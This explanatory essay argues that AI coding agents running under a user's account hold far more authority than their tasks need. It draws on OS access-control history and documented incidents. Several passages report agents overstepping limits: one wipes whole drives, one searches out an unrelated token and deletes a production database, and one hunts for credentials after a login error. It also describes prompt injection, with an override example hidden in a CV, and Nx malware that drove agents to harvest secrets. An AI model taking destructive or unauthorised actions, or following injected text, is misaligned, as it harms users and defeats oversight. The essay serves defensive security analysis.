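# AI agents that run with all of a user's permissions, and the case for treating a personal computer as shared by several actors

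## How a personal computer decides what a program may do

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or sending mail, to reach a goal that a user has set. On a personal computer, an agent usually runs under the user's account, like any other program, so it can open, change and send nearly everything the user can. This arrangement dates from when several people shared one large machine and designers wanted to protect each user's files from the other users. Linux, macOS and Windows still work mainly this way.

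### Accounts, processes and nine bits

A running program is called a process. On Linux, every process has numbers that identify a user and one or more groups, and the Linux manual's *credentials(7)* page describes where they come from. When a user opens a program from a menu or a terminal, a process already running under her account creates a child process, which inherits its parent's user and group numbers and then loads the new program. Loading the program doesn't change these numbers, except for a few specially marked programs that run as whoever owns the program file. A calculator, a browser and a script she just downloaded therefore all run as the same user.

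Files carry matching information: an owner, a group and nine permission bits. Three bits apply to the owner, three to members of the group and three to everybody else. Each set has one bit for reading, one for writing and one for executing, which means running the file as a program. Suppose Maya owns a file called `taxes.txt`, its group is `family`, and Linux prints its bits as `rw-r-----`. Maya may read and write the file, members of the family group may read it, and nobody else may do anything with it.

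When a process tries to open the file, Linux compares the process's user and group numbers with the file's, in the order given in the Linux manual's *path_resolution(7)* page. If the process's user number matches the owner's, Linux applies the owner's three bits. If not, but one of the process's group numbers matches the file's group, Linux applies the group's bits. Otherwise, it applies the bits for everybody else.

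| Program | Account it runs under | Bits that decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text editor | Maya, the owner | `rw-` | May read and change the file |
| Card game | Maya, the owner | `rw-` | May read and change the file |
| Text editor | Tom, in the family group | `r--` | May read the file |
| Text editor | A guest | `---` | May not open the file |

The card game gets the same answer as the text editor because nothing in the check could make the answers differ. The nine bits have no room for a program's name, for its purpose, or for what Maya wanted when she started it. (A process that runs as the administrator, the "superuser", traditionally skips even this check.)

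Windows lets an owner write a longer list of who may use a file, but the entries are still mostly people's accounts and groups. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) puts the Unix and Windows NT file systems in the same class and explains why permissions came to be assigned to accounts. A list attached to a file has to name whoever may use the file, and an administrator can keep a list of accounts up to date because accounts rarely change, while processes constantly start and stop. macOS has since added privacy permissions for individual applications, which it checks in addition to the account.

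### Permission, authority and least privilege

An actor is anyone or anything whose actions a computer could attribute and limit separately, such as a person, a program or an agent. A permission is a single right that the system grants, such as the right to read `taxes.txt`. Authority is broader and covers everything an actor can bring about, directly or through other programs and accounts. Miller and Shapiro illustrated the difference in *Paradigm Regained* (2003). Bob has no permission to read a certain file, but Alice does, and she sends him copies. Bob then has authority to read the file, although he isn't listed in its permission settings.

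On a personal computer, a program's authority can far exceed its permissions. For example, a browser stores small files that keep its user logged in to websites. Permission to read one of those files is one right among many thousands, but it may give a program access to the user's mail or bank account.

A program on such a machine has most of its authority only because of the account it runs under. The security literature calls this ambient authority. Miller and colleagues compared it to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens for anyone with the right to pass. A Unix program opening a file presents no credential and does not specify in what capacity it is acting. This is convenient for programmers, who do not have to keep track of rights, but it also means that a program can use a right that neither its programmer nor its user had in mind.

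The usual standard here is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder included among their rules for designing secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine after a misuse. Personal computers have never come close to meeting this standard. Miller and Shapiro give the example of the card game Solitaire, which needs to draw in its own window, receive clicks and keystrokes, and perhaps save one file. It runs with all of the user's authority, so it could read her email and sell what it found without breaking any of the system's rules.

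Two Unix commands from the same paper show why a program's authority is hard to reduce. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` copies one file to another. The `cp` program receives only the two file names and must open the files itself. Since the user could have typed any names, the least authority `cp` can work with is all of her authority over the file system. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` has the same effect, but the shell, the program that reads the user's typed commands, opens both files and passes them to `cat` already open. The `cat` program needs no other access, but it still runs with the user's full authority because the system starts programs that way.

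### The confused deputy

A program that has more authority than it needs can do harm even if it isn't malicious. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

The machine had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff also had the compiler collect statistics on how people used the programming language. It wrote these to a file called STAT in SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write files in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which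 allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence from the staff, and had no way to specify which it was using for each file. The compiler was a confused deputy, a program that one party leads into misusing authority that another party gave it.

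Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found each inadequate. Banning output to other directories would have stopped useful work. Banning output to SYSX would have shut out people with a legitimate claim to write there, and banning the name BILL would have left every other sensitive file exposed. Tymshare let the compiler specify which of its two authorities it meant to use, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that identify a file and carry the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a token for her debugging file, much as the shell gives `cat` an open file, and supplying a bare name like BILL would not give the compiler access.

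### Why the default was tolerable

Personal computers continued to give every program all of the user's permissions, and on most days this did no harm, because an ordinary program's code limits what it does. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that an app generally has one purpose and a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can work out in advance which permissions it needs, and an outsider can check this by examining the code. A user who starts a photo editor shows by that choice that she wants to change some photos and leave her mail alone. The operating system has no record of that wish, but the photo editor's code mostly stays within it.

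Malicious software had long exploited the fact that programs run with all of a user's permissions. A Trojan horse is a program that a user runs for one purpose but that carries out another. It works because, in Hardy's terms, whoever runs a program yields authority to it. An attacker who exploits a bug in an honest program also gains the ability to do whatever that program could do. Miller and Shapiro insisted that in such cases the operating system is working exactly as specified, and that the fault lies in the access control paradigm, meaning the model of who may use what and the way of thinking behind it. They called virus checkers and firewalls stopgaps and thought security "hopeless" while programs ran this way.

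The diagnosis has held up better than the forecast. Ordinary computing kept much the same design for two more decades, partly because people can sort programs into good and bad. App stores, virus checkers and users' own caution all do this, imperfectly. But this sorting relies on a program's character staying the same, so that a judgment made today is still right tomorrow.

### What changes with an agent

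Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent as a model that calls tools in a loop. The user writes a task in ordinary language, and the model responds by requesting a tool. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model works from. The model then chooses the next step, and the loop continues until the model treats the task as finished. An agent asked to find information about an event in recent emails and save a summary might search the mailbox, retrieve several messages and write a file.

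No developer settled that sequence beforehand, or the permissions it requires. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers keep code and lists of problems, that the work is done. The agent needs only to reach one page and write in one comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. Now the agent needs only to read, and it should lose the right to comment. The correct permissions have changed between the two messages, although the process and the account have stayed the same.

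A mail program can also search, draft, delete and send, but it sends a message when Maya presses the button. Her click shows what she wants done, which the permission bits don't record. When one agent does all four jobs, the model's output determines which of them happens and to which message, so the computer can infer almost nothing about what Maya wants from the fact that she started the agent. She also can't easily limit the agent's authority beforehand. The `cp` command is given two exact names, but an agent may be told to "clear out the old drafts" and have to work out which drafts count as old.

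Agents also read text written by strangers. Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads text in a file, page or message and wrongly treats it as instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in a CV to ignore earlier instructions and approve the application, and the model follows it. When the target is an agent with tools, the injected text can cause it to take an action instead of giving a bad score. The US standards institute NIST calls this agent hijacking.

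David C's title compares prompt injection with an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent that attack completely because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model receives both in one stream of text, with no such separation, and predicts what comes next, so David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. Developers can lower the success rate by training models to give priority to the user's words or by marking outside text as data, but these measures don't create a boundary between commands and data.

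A flat rule against following instructions found during a task would not work either, because agents need some of them. A tool's documentation is a set of instructions, and an agent summarising issue 745 may rightly go on to read a second issue that the first depends on. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a useful adjustment from an attack by where the text came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents have poor information about where text came from.

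David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable" deputy. An agent's position closely resembles that of Hardy's compiler at Tymshare, but is worse in one respect. The compiler confused two authorities, and a better interface could have let it specify which one to use. An agent may hold only the user's authority, but it confuses whose instructions it is carrying out. An interface for choosing between authorities does not help if the model chooses after reading the attacker's text.

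### Three sources of harm

Agents can cause damage without an attacker being involved. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) lists four reasons why the company's coding agent might do something dangerous, which reduce to three for a user's purposes.

An agent may do something the user didn't want for three reasons. The first is the agent's own mistake. It may understand the goal but get a fact wrong, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy and wiping it. The second is an outsider's instruction, which on a personal computer mostly means prompt injection. The third is pursuing a goal beyond what the user meant. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent met a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began to search configuration files for other credentials. It had the facts right and was trying to finish the job, but nobody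 had offered it those credentials. Anthropic lists a model that pursues a goal of its own as a separate category, and wrote in March 2026 that it was not then seeing this in practice. The motive would be different, but the agent would still be using the user's authority for something the user never asked for.

NIST divided the threats a little differently in a request for information in the Federal Register (2026). It separated attacks through hostile data, models with a planted backdoor, and uncompromised models whose behaviour is still a threat. A backdoor is an instruction that an outsider puts in the model before the user installs the agent. The last category can include both honest mistakes and overreach, which can be hard to tell apart in practice. In one case, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a code project), and it deleted the ones on the shared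 server. Anthropic classed the agent as overeager, but someone else might say it misunderstood the request.

The sources matter because they call for different remedies. A filter for hostile text will not stop an agent from misjudging which copy is the test copy. Withholding a permission works against all three sources, since an agent that cannot delete a file will not delete it by mistake, because it was instructed to, or out of excessive zeal. However, this remedy cannot be used for permissions that the task needs.

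### One account, several actors

Saltzer and Schroeder used "principal" for the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and they called it the unit of accountability. When an agent runs under Maya's account, she and the agent are one principal. The file check treats them alike, and if `taxes.txt` changes overnight, the system lists her as the owner of the process that changed it. The Decentralized Identity Foundation traces this problem to the first multi-user systems, whose designers based access control on strict isolation between users. In its view, people managed with this design until agents based on language models arrived. The remedy it favours is delegation, in which a person gives another actor part of their authority to use on their behalf.

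An essay on recording delegation in the operating system states the larger claim behind this, that a personal computer is no longer one person's machine in the sense its access rules assume, because it now hosts several actors who deserve different levels of trust. A sceptic can answer that it always did, since every game and browser contains strangers' code, and that an agent is one more program to be careful with. If so, better prompts or tighter isolation of the process might be enough, and the computer would not need to treat the agent as a separate actor. Deciding between these views requires examining actual cases to see what the agent could do, what the user meant it to do, and whether the computer could distinguish the two.

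## A coding agent started from a terminal: what it can reach, and two cases of destruction

A coding agent writes and runs software. Suppose Maya opens a terminal in the folder of one of her projects, types the agent's name and asks it to fix a failing test. The agent runs with her user number, like any other program she starts. Its most powerful tool runs shell commands, which also have her user number, as does anything they start. If the project's tests run a script that a stranger wrote, that script has all of Maya's permissions too.

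The folder where the user started the agent doesn't limit what the agent can reach. A command acts in that folder by default, but it can name any other place on the disk. Many coding agents ask for approval before running a command, which lets the user refuse it but doesn't limit what it can do once it runs.

### What the process can reach

The agent needs the project's files and can read, change or delete all of them. It can do the same to nearly everything else in Maya's home folder, including her documents, photos and other projects.

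The home folder also contains hidden folders where programs keep their settings. One of them, `.ssh`, usually holds the keys a programmer uses to log in to servers and upload code. The SSH program will not use a private key that other users can read. This rule keeps out Tom and the guest, but not the agent, which runs as the owner. A passphrase on the key offers limited protection, because many people unlock the key once and leave it with a helper program, which by default lets any process running under their account use it.

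Cloud services have similar files. Amazon's command-line tools, for example, look for keys in `.aws/credentials`. Other keys sit in environment variables, which are named values that a program passes to its child processes, so an agent may receive them without opening any file. In *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop*, the programmer Sophie Alpert (2025) complained that there is no good way to give an agent access to everything on a computer except the password manager, the bank, the Amazon credentials and the keys in environment variables. Separate user accounts would form a boundary, but in practice people do all their work in one account.

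The agent can open the folder where a browser keeps its history, cookies and saved passwords, but browsers encrypt some of this data, and how well the encryption protects it from other programs the user runs varies between systems. A password manager also keeps its contents encrypted until the user unlocks it.

An agent that can edit Maya's shell start-up file or her scheduled jobs can cause commands to run long after it has finished. The shell runs the commands in its start-up file whenever Maya opens a terminal, and a scheduler runs others at set times. These commands run as ordinary processes under Maya's account, so closing the agent doesn't necessarily stop them.

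The agent normally can't alter other people's files or the core of the operating system without an administrator's password. macOS separately restricts access to certain folders, but the agent may be able to use privacy permissions that the user has already given to the terminal.

A credential stored on the disk can let the agent act on other computers. A token, for example, is a string of characters that a server accepts as proof that the sender is allowed to do something. Permission bits determine who can read the file containing the token, but the server applies its own rules, and most servers accept a valid token from anyone who sends it. Prisma, a company that hosts databases, gives its customers a connection string that includes a password. According to Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, anyone who has the string can read and write the whole database, and the customer can't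 restrict it to certain tables or make it read-only. A program that is only allowed to read Maya's files can therefore erase a database in another country if one of those files contains such a string and the program can use the network.

Agents come across these files during ordinary work. A user reported in a post on Google's developer forum, *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*, that an agent had displayed the secrets in a project's `.env` file, where programmers commonly keep passwords, and had contacted outside services without asking. The user stopped the session and began replacing the credentials.

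### What one repair needs

The agent has far more permissions than it needs to fix Maya's failing test. The table covers the case where the test uses only data on her own computer.

| Resource | What the repair needs | What the agent's process holds | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project folder | Reading the code, changing a few files, running the test | Reading, changing and deleting everything, including the saved history | Deleting the history or unrelated code |
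| Rest of the home folder | Perhaps reading some shared libraries and settings | Reading, changing and deleting nearly everything | Documents, photos, other projects |
| SSH keys | Nothing | Reading the keys, or using them once unlocked | Logging in to every server that accepts them |
| Cloud tokens and API keys | Nothing | Reading them and sending them to the services | Whatever each service allows the token to do |
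| Browser data | Nothing | Reading the files, some of them encrypted | History, perhaps open sessions on websites |
| Start-up files and scheduled jobs | Nothing | Changing them | Commands that run after the repair |
| Network | Perhaps one package from one site | Connections to any address | A way to send files out or to use a stolen token |
| Time | Until the test passes | Until every process it started has ended, and longer for a copied key | Everything after the test passes |

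Before the agent began, Maya could not have filled in the second column exactly. For example, the test might be failing because of an outdated library, and the agent would then need to download a new one. But that uncertainty mostly affects the project folder, the libraries and the network. Fixing a failing test is very unlikely to require her browser history.

Maya has all these permissions because she has many other things to do. *Identity Segmentation and the Agent Permission Problem*, from the security newsletter Margin of Safety, makes this point about employees, whose accounts accumulate the permissions for every task they perform. This works tolerably because a person usually understands which permissions belong together, but an agent that takes over one task receives all the employee's permissions.

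### The drive that Antigravity wiped

Google released Antigravity, a programming tool built around an agent, in November 2025. Later that month, a Greek photographer and designer, whom reports identify as Tassos M, was using it to build a small program for rating photos and sorting them into folders. According to his Reddit account, as retold in Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part*, he had to delete the program's cache of temporary files to restart its server. He asked the agent to delete the cache, and it deleted the contents of his D: drive.

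The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026) dates this to 27 November and gives the command as `rmdir /s /q d:\`. On Windows, `rmdir` removes a folder, `/s` includes everything inside it, and `/q` turns off the confirmation prompt. The path `d:\` is the root of the drive, the folder that contains all the others. Antigravity did not ask for confirmation either, because Tassos had turned on Turbo mode, in which the agent runs terminal commands without seeking approval (PiunikaWeb, 2025).

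The agent could delete the files on D: without a stolen password because it ran under Tassos's account, which had permission to delete them. When Tassos asked whether he had ever given permission to wipe the drive, the agent answered that he absolutely had not. He hadn't asked it to do so, but Windows allowed the deletion because it checks only the account's permissions.

He recovered little from the drive. He ran a recovery program, Recuva, but Fudzilla (2025) reported that it could not restore any images, videos or other media. PiunikaWeb reported that he had most of his work on another drive, so stories that the disk was irrecoverable were accurate but made the loss of work sound worse than it was. Notebookcheck added that the current project's folder survived, which fits poorly with reports that the drive was completely empty.

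Most of the explanation for the error comes from the agent, which reviewed its logs and reported that it had targeted the root of the drive instead of the project folder. The command is consistent with that explanation, but the agent got at least one detail wrong. Fudzilla quotes it as saying that the `/q` option bypassed the Recycle Bin, although `rmdir` never uses the Recycle Bin. Google said it was investigating.

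People also argued about whose fault it was. Some Reddit users thought Turbo mode was an obvious risk, and others said Tassos should have kept backups or run the agent in a container, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. He replied that a setting with even a small chance of causing such a catastrophe should stay off. He described himself as a casual developer and said that nothing during the installation had suggested these precautions.

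In *CRITICAL BUG* (2026), a post on Google's forum, a user described asking Antigravity on 21 July 2026 to stop a download job, delete the working folders from that session and start again. The agent ran `rmdir /s /q \`, where the backslash means the root of the current drive, in this case C:. The user first reported losing decades of files beyond recovery, but later wrote that cloud copies had saved most of them, although Windows needed a full reinstallation. Other users answered that Antigravity asks for approval before it runs commands, and that anyone who automates that approval is responsible for the result. The user replied that people get used to clicking "approve" when requests are frequent and the agent has run smoothly for hours.

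A second complainant, David_Alves, reported in *Antigravity Delete My C* that he had lost the files on two computers in about two months. The second time, the agent also deleted the Git folders, which held his project's earlier versions. Someone replied on the forum to apologise and say that the matter had gone to internal teams for investigation. These are individual reports, and none includes an independent examination of the computer.

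Google later added a sandbox for terminal commands. According to its documentation, as quoted by DeepakNess, the sandbox was off by default and at first worked only on macOS, so it would not have protected a Windows user like Tassos. In another forum thread, *Running commands causes agent stuck on "Working..." with Sandboxed mode*, a user reported that a fresh installation started with full access.

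### The PocketOS database

Antigravity destroyed files on the user's computer. In April 2026, an agent used a credential from a local file to delete data held by another company.

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with a hosting company called Railway. It had a production environment, which customers used, and a staging environment for testing changes. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the incident to 24 April.

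According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it encountered a credential that didn't match. Without consulting anyone, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a storage disk at Railway. It had no token for this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send the command `volumeDelete` to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the company instructions. The volume held the production database. Crane said that the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups stored with the volume.

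Crane had not asked for any deletion. The agent wrote afterwards, in what Crane calls a confession, that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. So the agent first went beyond its task by looking for a credential, and then was wrong about what the deletion would affect. The search for a credential closely resembles the case in Anthropic's incident log, where an agent reacted to a login error by searching for other credentials.

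Railway's server had no way to detect any of this. Abdelwahab, giving the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explained that the request carried a valid token, so the API treated it like a command from a person or an automated script. The token showed that somebody with access to Crane's account had once created it, but not that Crane had wanted it for web domains or that an agent was now using it.

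For more than a day PocketOS seemed to have lost three months of data. It restored an old backup, and on Saturday Crane helped customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while people arrived to collect cars. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that the recovery appeared complete, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had everything back.

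Crane and Railway disagree about the backups, but both accounts can be true. Crane objected that Railway stored backups in the same volume as the data, citing a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard. The off-site copies existed, but Crane couldn't access them himself, and by his account Railway could not say after 30 hours whether a recovery was possible.

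They disagree more substantially about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource, so each one gave full control. Abdelwahab answered that tokens could be limited to one workspace, project or environment, but that this one covered the entire account. He conceded that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice clear and that the easiest path produced too much access. But he does not describe any tokens limited by operation, such as one that can change a domain but not delete a disk. He mentions finer permissions only for outside applications that log in on a user's behalf. If Crane needed to manage the domains of the production environment, a token confined to that environment might still have allowed the deletion.

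Landymore warned in *Claude Deleted a Company’s Entire Database* that Crane's story relies heavily on the agent's diagnosis of itself, which isn't wholly reliable. When asked why it did something, a model produces a plausible explanation that may not describe what led to the action. The command and its result are more certain, because Railway confirmed both.

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. The Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blamed the decision to give an agent access to production. Crane would answer that he never knowingly made that decision, since he did not know what the token could do. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their role in the incident.

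Within days, Railway changed its API to hold deleted volumes for 48 hours before destroying them, as the dashboard already did. Abdelwahab also recommended that agents connect through a separate Railway service, where the user picks the projects an agent may touch and receives short-lived tokens that are never stored on disk. By September, Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) described a quicker way to connect agents to that service, using the login that the user already had in the terminal. This saves a step, but it again gives an agent a login that a person set up for her own use. The same update lets users restore a database to an earlier moment from the terminal, and puts the restored copy in a separate service so that the original survives.

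### Judgement, backups and permissions

Many people who commented on the two incidents thought permissions were irrelevant. Tassos's account had to be able to delete files, and Crane's business had to be able to manage its servers. A careful programmer checks the path before deleting a folder and asks before deleting a disk. The commenters blamed the agents' bad judgement and the users' poor backups, and expected better models and better habits to fix both.

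Much of this is correct. Either agent could have avoided the damage by checking one fact, and a recent, accessible backup would have reduced the PocketOS disaster to a brief disruption. Models are also improving. But Crane was using what he called the best model on sale, with written safety rules, and the rules did not prevent the deletion. The rule the agent quoted back to him forbade destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume through Railway's API is not a Git command, but the rule's purpose clearly covered it. Crane also pointed to a case from December 2025 in which a user told Cursor's agent not to run anything and it ran more commands anyway. He concluded that such instructions are advisory and that the systems that carry out the action have to enforce the limits.

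An agent with better judgement runs fewer wrong commands, but each one can still destroy anything its permissions allow. Margin of Safety recommends dividing a person's access into smaller parts to limit the consequences of an agent's bad judgement, while accepting that this won't fix the judgement itself. A user who runs an agent every day for years will eventually encounter its rare errors, so the damage the worst one can do matters even if the model is very good.

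The argument from backups also depends on permissions more than its supporters acknowledge. A backup helps only if the agent can't destroy it along with the original. As far as Crane could see, the copies beside his database were deleted with the volume. Railway's off-site copies survived because his token gave no control over them. Backups also don't help if an agent prints a password or sends it to an outside service, because restoring the file that held the password doesn't make it secret again. The user has to replace the password everywhere.

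Which permissions would have made the difference? The answers for the two incidents hardly overlap.

| Limit on the agent | Antigravity | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Changes only inside the project folder | Windows refuses to wipe the drive, but the agent can still delete the project | No effect, since the deletion took place at Railway |
| Reading only inside the project folder | No effect | The agent can't find the token, if the file lay outside the project |
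| No network access without approval | No effect | The request never leaves the computer unless Crane approves it |
| A token that can only change domains | No effect | Railway refuses the deletion |

Cursor now documents a sandbox that combines some of these limits. According to Cursor, commands inside it can read the whole file system, can write only in the workspace and temporary folders, and have no network access by default. With those settings, a command like the one that emptied Tassos's drive would fail if the workspace were a single project folder. An agent like Crane's could still read the token, and only the network block would stop it from using the token. Cursor asks the user to approve commands that need to run outside the sandbox, so a single approval could still let an agent delete a database.

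None of the limits in the table protects data that an agent must be able to change for its task. An agent that may edit Maya's project can ruin it, and David_Alves's missing Git folders suggest that it can ruin the saved history too. If Crane had asked the agent to remove an old staging volume, it would have needed the right to delete volumes in staging. A token limited to staging would have protected production only if the two environments kept their data on separate volumes. The agent admitted that it had not checked whether they did, and this is unclear from both Crane's account and Railway's. To protect data that the agent must be able to change, users still depend on the agent's judgement, a delay before deletion, and backups.

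### How often agents exceed their permissions

Two well-documented disasters and some forum posts can't show how common such events are. People often cite figures from *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents*, a survey report published in April 2026 by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes security practices. In it, 53% of organisations said that their agents exceed intended permissions "occasionally or sometimes", and 47% reported a security incident involving an agent.

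The alliance's press release, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), describes the method. The alliance collected 445 responses online from IT and security professionals in September and November 2025. Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The alliance's analysts interpreted the data. Zenity's business gave it a reason to prefer questions that make the problem look large, though that doesn't make the answers false.

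The release also states that only 8% said their agents never exceed their permissions. The other 39%, who gave neither this answer nor one of those behind the 53%, might have said "rarely", "often" or "don't know". Zenity's chief executive nevertheless said in the release that violations are routine for nine in ten organisations, a figure that seems to count everyone who did not answer "never".

The category of scope violations is broad as well. In *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026), the alliance gives the example of a purchasing agent that should only suggest suppliers but emails one of them to ask for a quote. This counts as a scope violation, just as deleting a company's database would. The survey also covers agents in customer service and other departments, and many of these agents don't run on anybody's personal computer.

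Even with a neutral sponsor and a narrower definition, the survey could not produce an incident rate, because it counts organisations rather than incidents. A rate is the number of incidents divided by the amount of use, such as tasks completed or hours worked. A firm where one agent overstepped once in a million tasks and a firm where it happens every day can both answer "sometimes". Firms with more agents are also more likely to report an incident, even if each agent is equally reliable.

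Other surveys from the same period show how much the wording and the sample matter. Five days after its first release, the alliance published *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), in which 65% of respondents reported agent-related incidents in the past year, compared with 47% in the earlier survey. TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds* reports on a survey of 202 IT and security leaders, 65% of whom said an agent had acted outside its intended scope. Of those surveyed, 94% were confident that their agents did not have too much access, but only 33% limited them to the access their work required.

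Organisations may also be unable to count these events accurately. Only 16% of respondents in the April survey were highly confident they could detect threats specific to agents. A month earlier, in the alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% said they could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. When an agent deletes a folder under an employee's account, such an organisation may well attribute the deletion to the employee.

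## The Nx attack of August 2025: malicious software that used agents already installed

On 26 August 2025, malicious software began launching agents on other people's computers and telling them to look for files likely to contain passwords and keys. It arrived inside Nx, a tool programmers use to build and test large software projects. Tassos and Crane, by contrast, had each started an agent and given it a task themselves.

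### How the attacker got into the packages

Programmers install Nx from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's post-mortem for the project, puts Nx's installs at about six million a week. Anyone with the project's npm token could publish a new version, and the attacker got the token through GitHub, where Nx keeps its code.

Nx had an automated job on GitHub that checked the titles of proposed changes. The job pasted each title into a shell script, so any commands in the title would run. The attacker proposed a change with commands in its title. The team had already removed the faulty job from the main branch, but in its security advisory, reproduced in Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c*, it says it believes the attacker targeted an old branch that still had the job. The team hadn't seen how anyone could use the job to steal secrets, because the job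 had no access to any. But it had a GitHub token that could change the repository and start other jobs. The attacker used that token to start the job that publishes Nx, with an altered script that sent the npm token to an outside address.

That GitHub token was so powerful because Nx's repository still had an old default setting that let automated jobs both read and write to it. GitHub changed the default to read-only in February 2023, but only for new repositories.

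The first malicious version appeared at 6:32 p.m. US Eastern time, and npm had removed the main packages by 10:44 p.m. This is the four-hour period given in the post-mortem. In *s1ngularity*, a report for the security company StepSecurity, Kurmi (2025) counted five hours and 20 minutes, which matches the time until Nx locked out the compromised account. Two minor packages stayed up until the next morning.

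### What the installed script did

A package on npm can include a script that runs as soon as the package is installed. The script in the malicious Nx versions quit immediately on Windows but ran in full on macOS and Linux. Some victims had not chosen to install Nx that day. Kurmi reported that Nx Console, an add-on for code editors, fetched the newest Nx to check its version number, so opening the editor could be enough to run the script.

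The script first copied the environment variables, read npm's credentials file and obtained the user's token from GitHub's command-line program, all without using an agent. It then looked for three agents that run from a terminal: Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent in a mode that skips approval prompts, with written instructions to search the disk for certain kinds of files and save a list of their locations. The script itself was then to collect the listed files.

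Finally, the script used the stolen GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's own account and uploaded everything there, in an encoding that anyone could reverse. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, suggests that this spared the attacker from setting up a server that investigators might trace. Because the repository was public, anyone else could download the secrets too. The script also edited the shell's start-up files so that every new terminal would try to shut the computer down.

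Kurmi called this the first known case of malware using programmers' AI tools in this way, though there had been at least one earlier attempt. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* recounts that somebody inserted a request to delete the user's files and cloud storage into a release of Amazon Q's software. The command was malformed, and Amazon said it did not succeed on any customer's system.

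### Counting victims, secrets and refusals

Because the stolen data was public, security firms could download it and measure the attack. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches public code for leaked passwords, published its figures within days, and Wiz later published a longer analysis.

| What they counted | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Over 1,700 users | 1,079 repositories containing a secret |
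| Different secrets exposed | Over 2,000 | 2,349, about half still valid when checked |
| Victims with an agent installed | Roughly 50% | 33% |
| What the agents did | Claude refused almost a quarter of requests, and agents yielded data in under a quarter of cases | 95 of 366 targeted systems produced the list |
| Private repositories exposed later | Over 6,700 | 10,767 |

Neither firm explains why one found an agent on half the machines and the other on a third. They used different samples, and GitGuardian counted repositories, which it sometimes calls systems. A machine that ran the script twice could create two repositories. Both samples leave out anyone without a usable GitHub token, because the script could not upload their data. The percentages therefore describe programmers who used Nx and had signed in to GitHub from the terminal, a group more likely than most to have a coding agent.

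GitGuardian suggests that many agents refused, and some said outright that they would not help to harvest credentials. But Wiz found that many runs failed for other reasons, so GitGuardian's 95 out of 366 does not imply a refusal rate of about three quarters. Some agents had run out of credit, some were not signed in properly, and some copies of Claude Code still required the user to approve the mode that skips approvals. Gemini refused less often than Claude, but its default restriction to the current project folder blocked almost a quarter of its runs. In many other cases, the agent searched only Nx's own folder and listed 14 or 15 harmless files.

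Wiz's first report, *s1ngularity*, said that the agents' searches succeeded in "hundreds of cases". In a later sample of over a thousand victims, Wiz found 250 uploads from these searches, containing more than 20,000 files. The files held fewer than 100 different working secrets, mostly keys for AI services and cloud platforms. Wiz had seen no successful theft of cryptocurrency, although the first version of the request asked the agents to look for wallets. The first report sounds far worse than the later finding, but the two are compatible if it counted any upload of files as a success.

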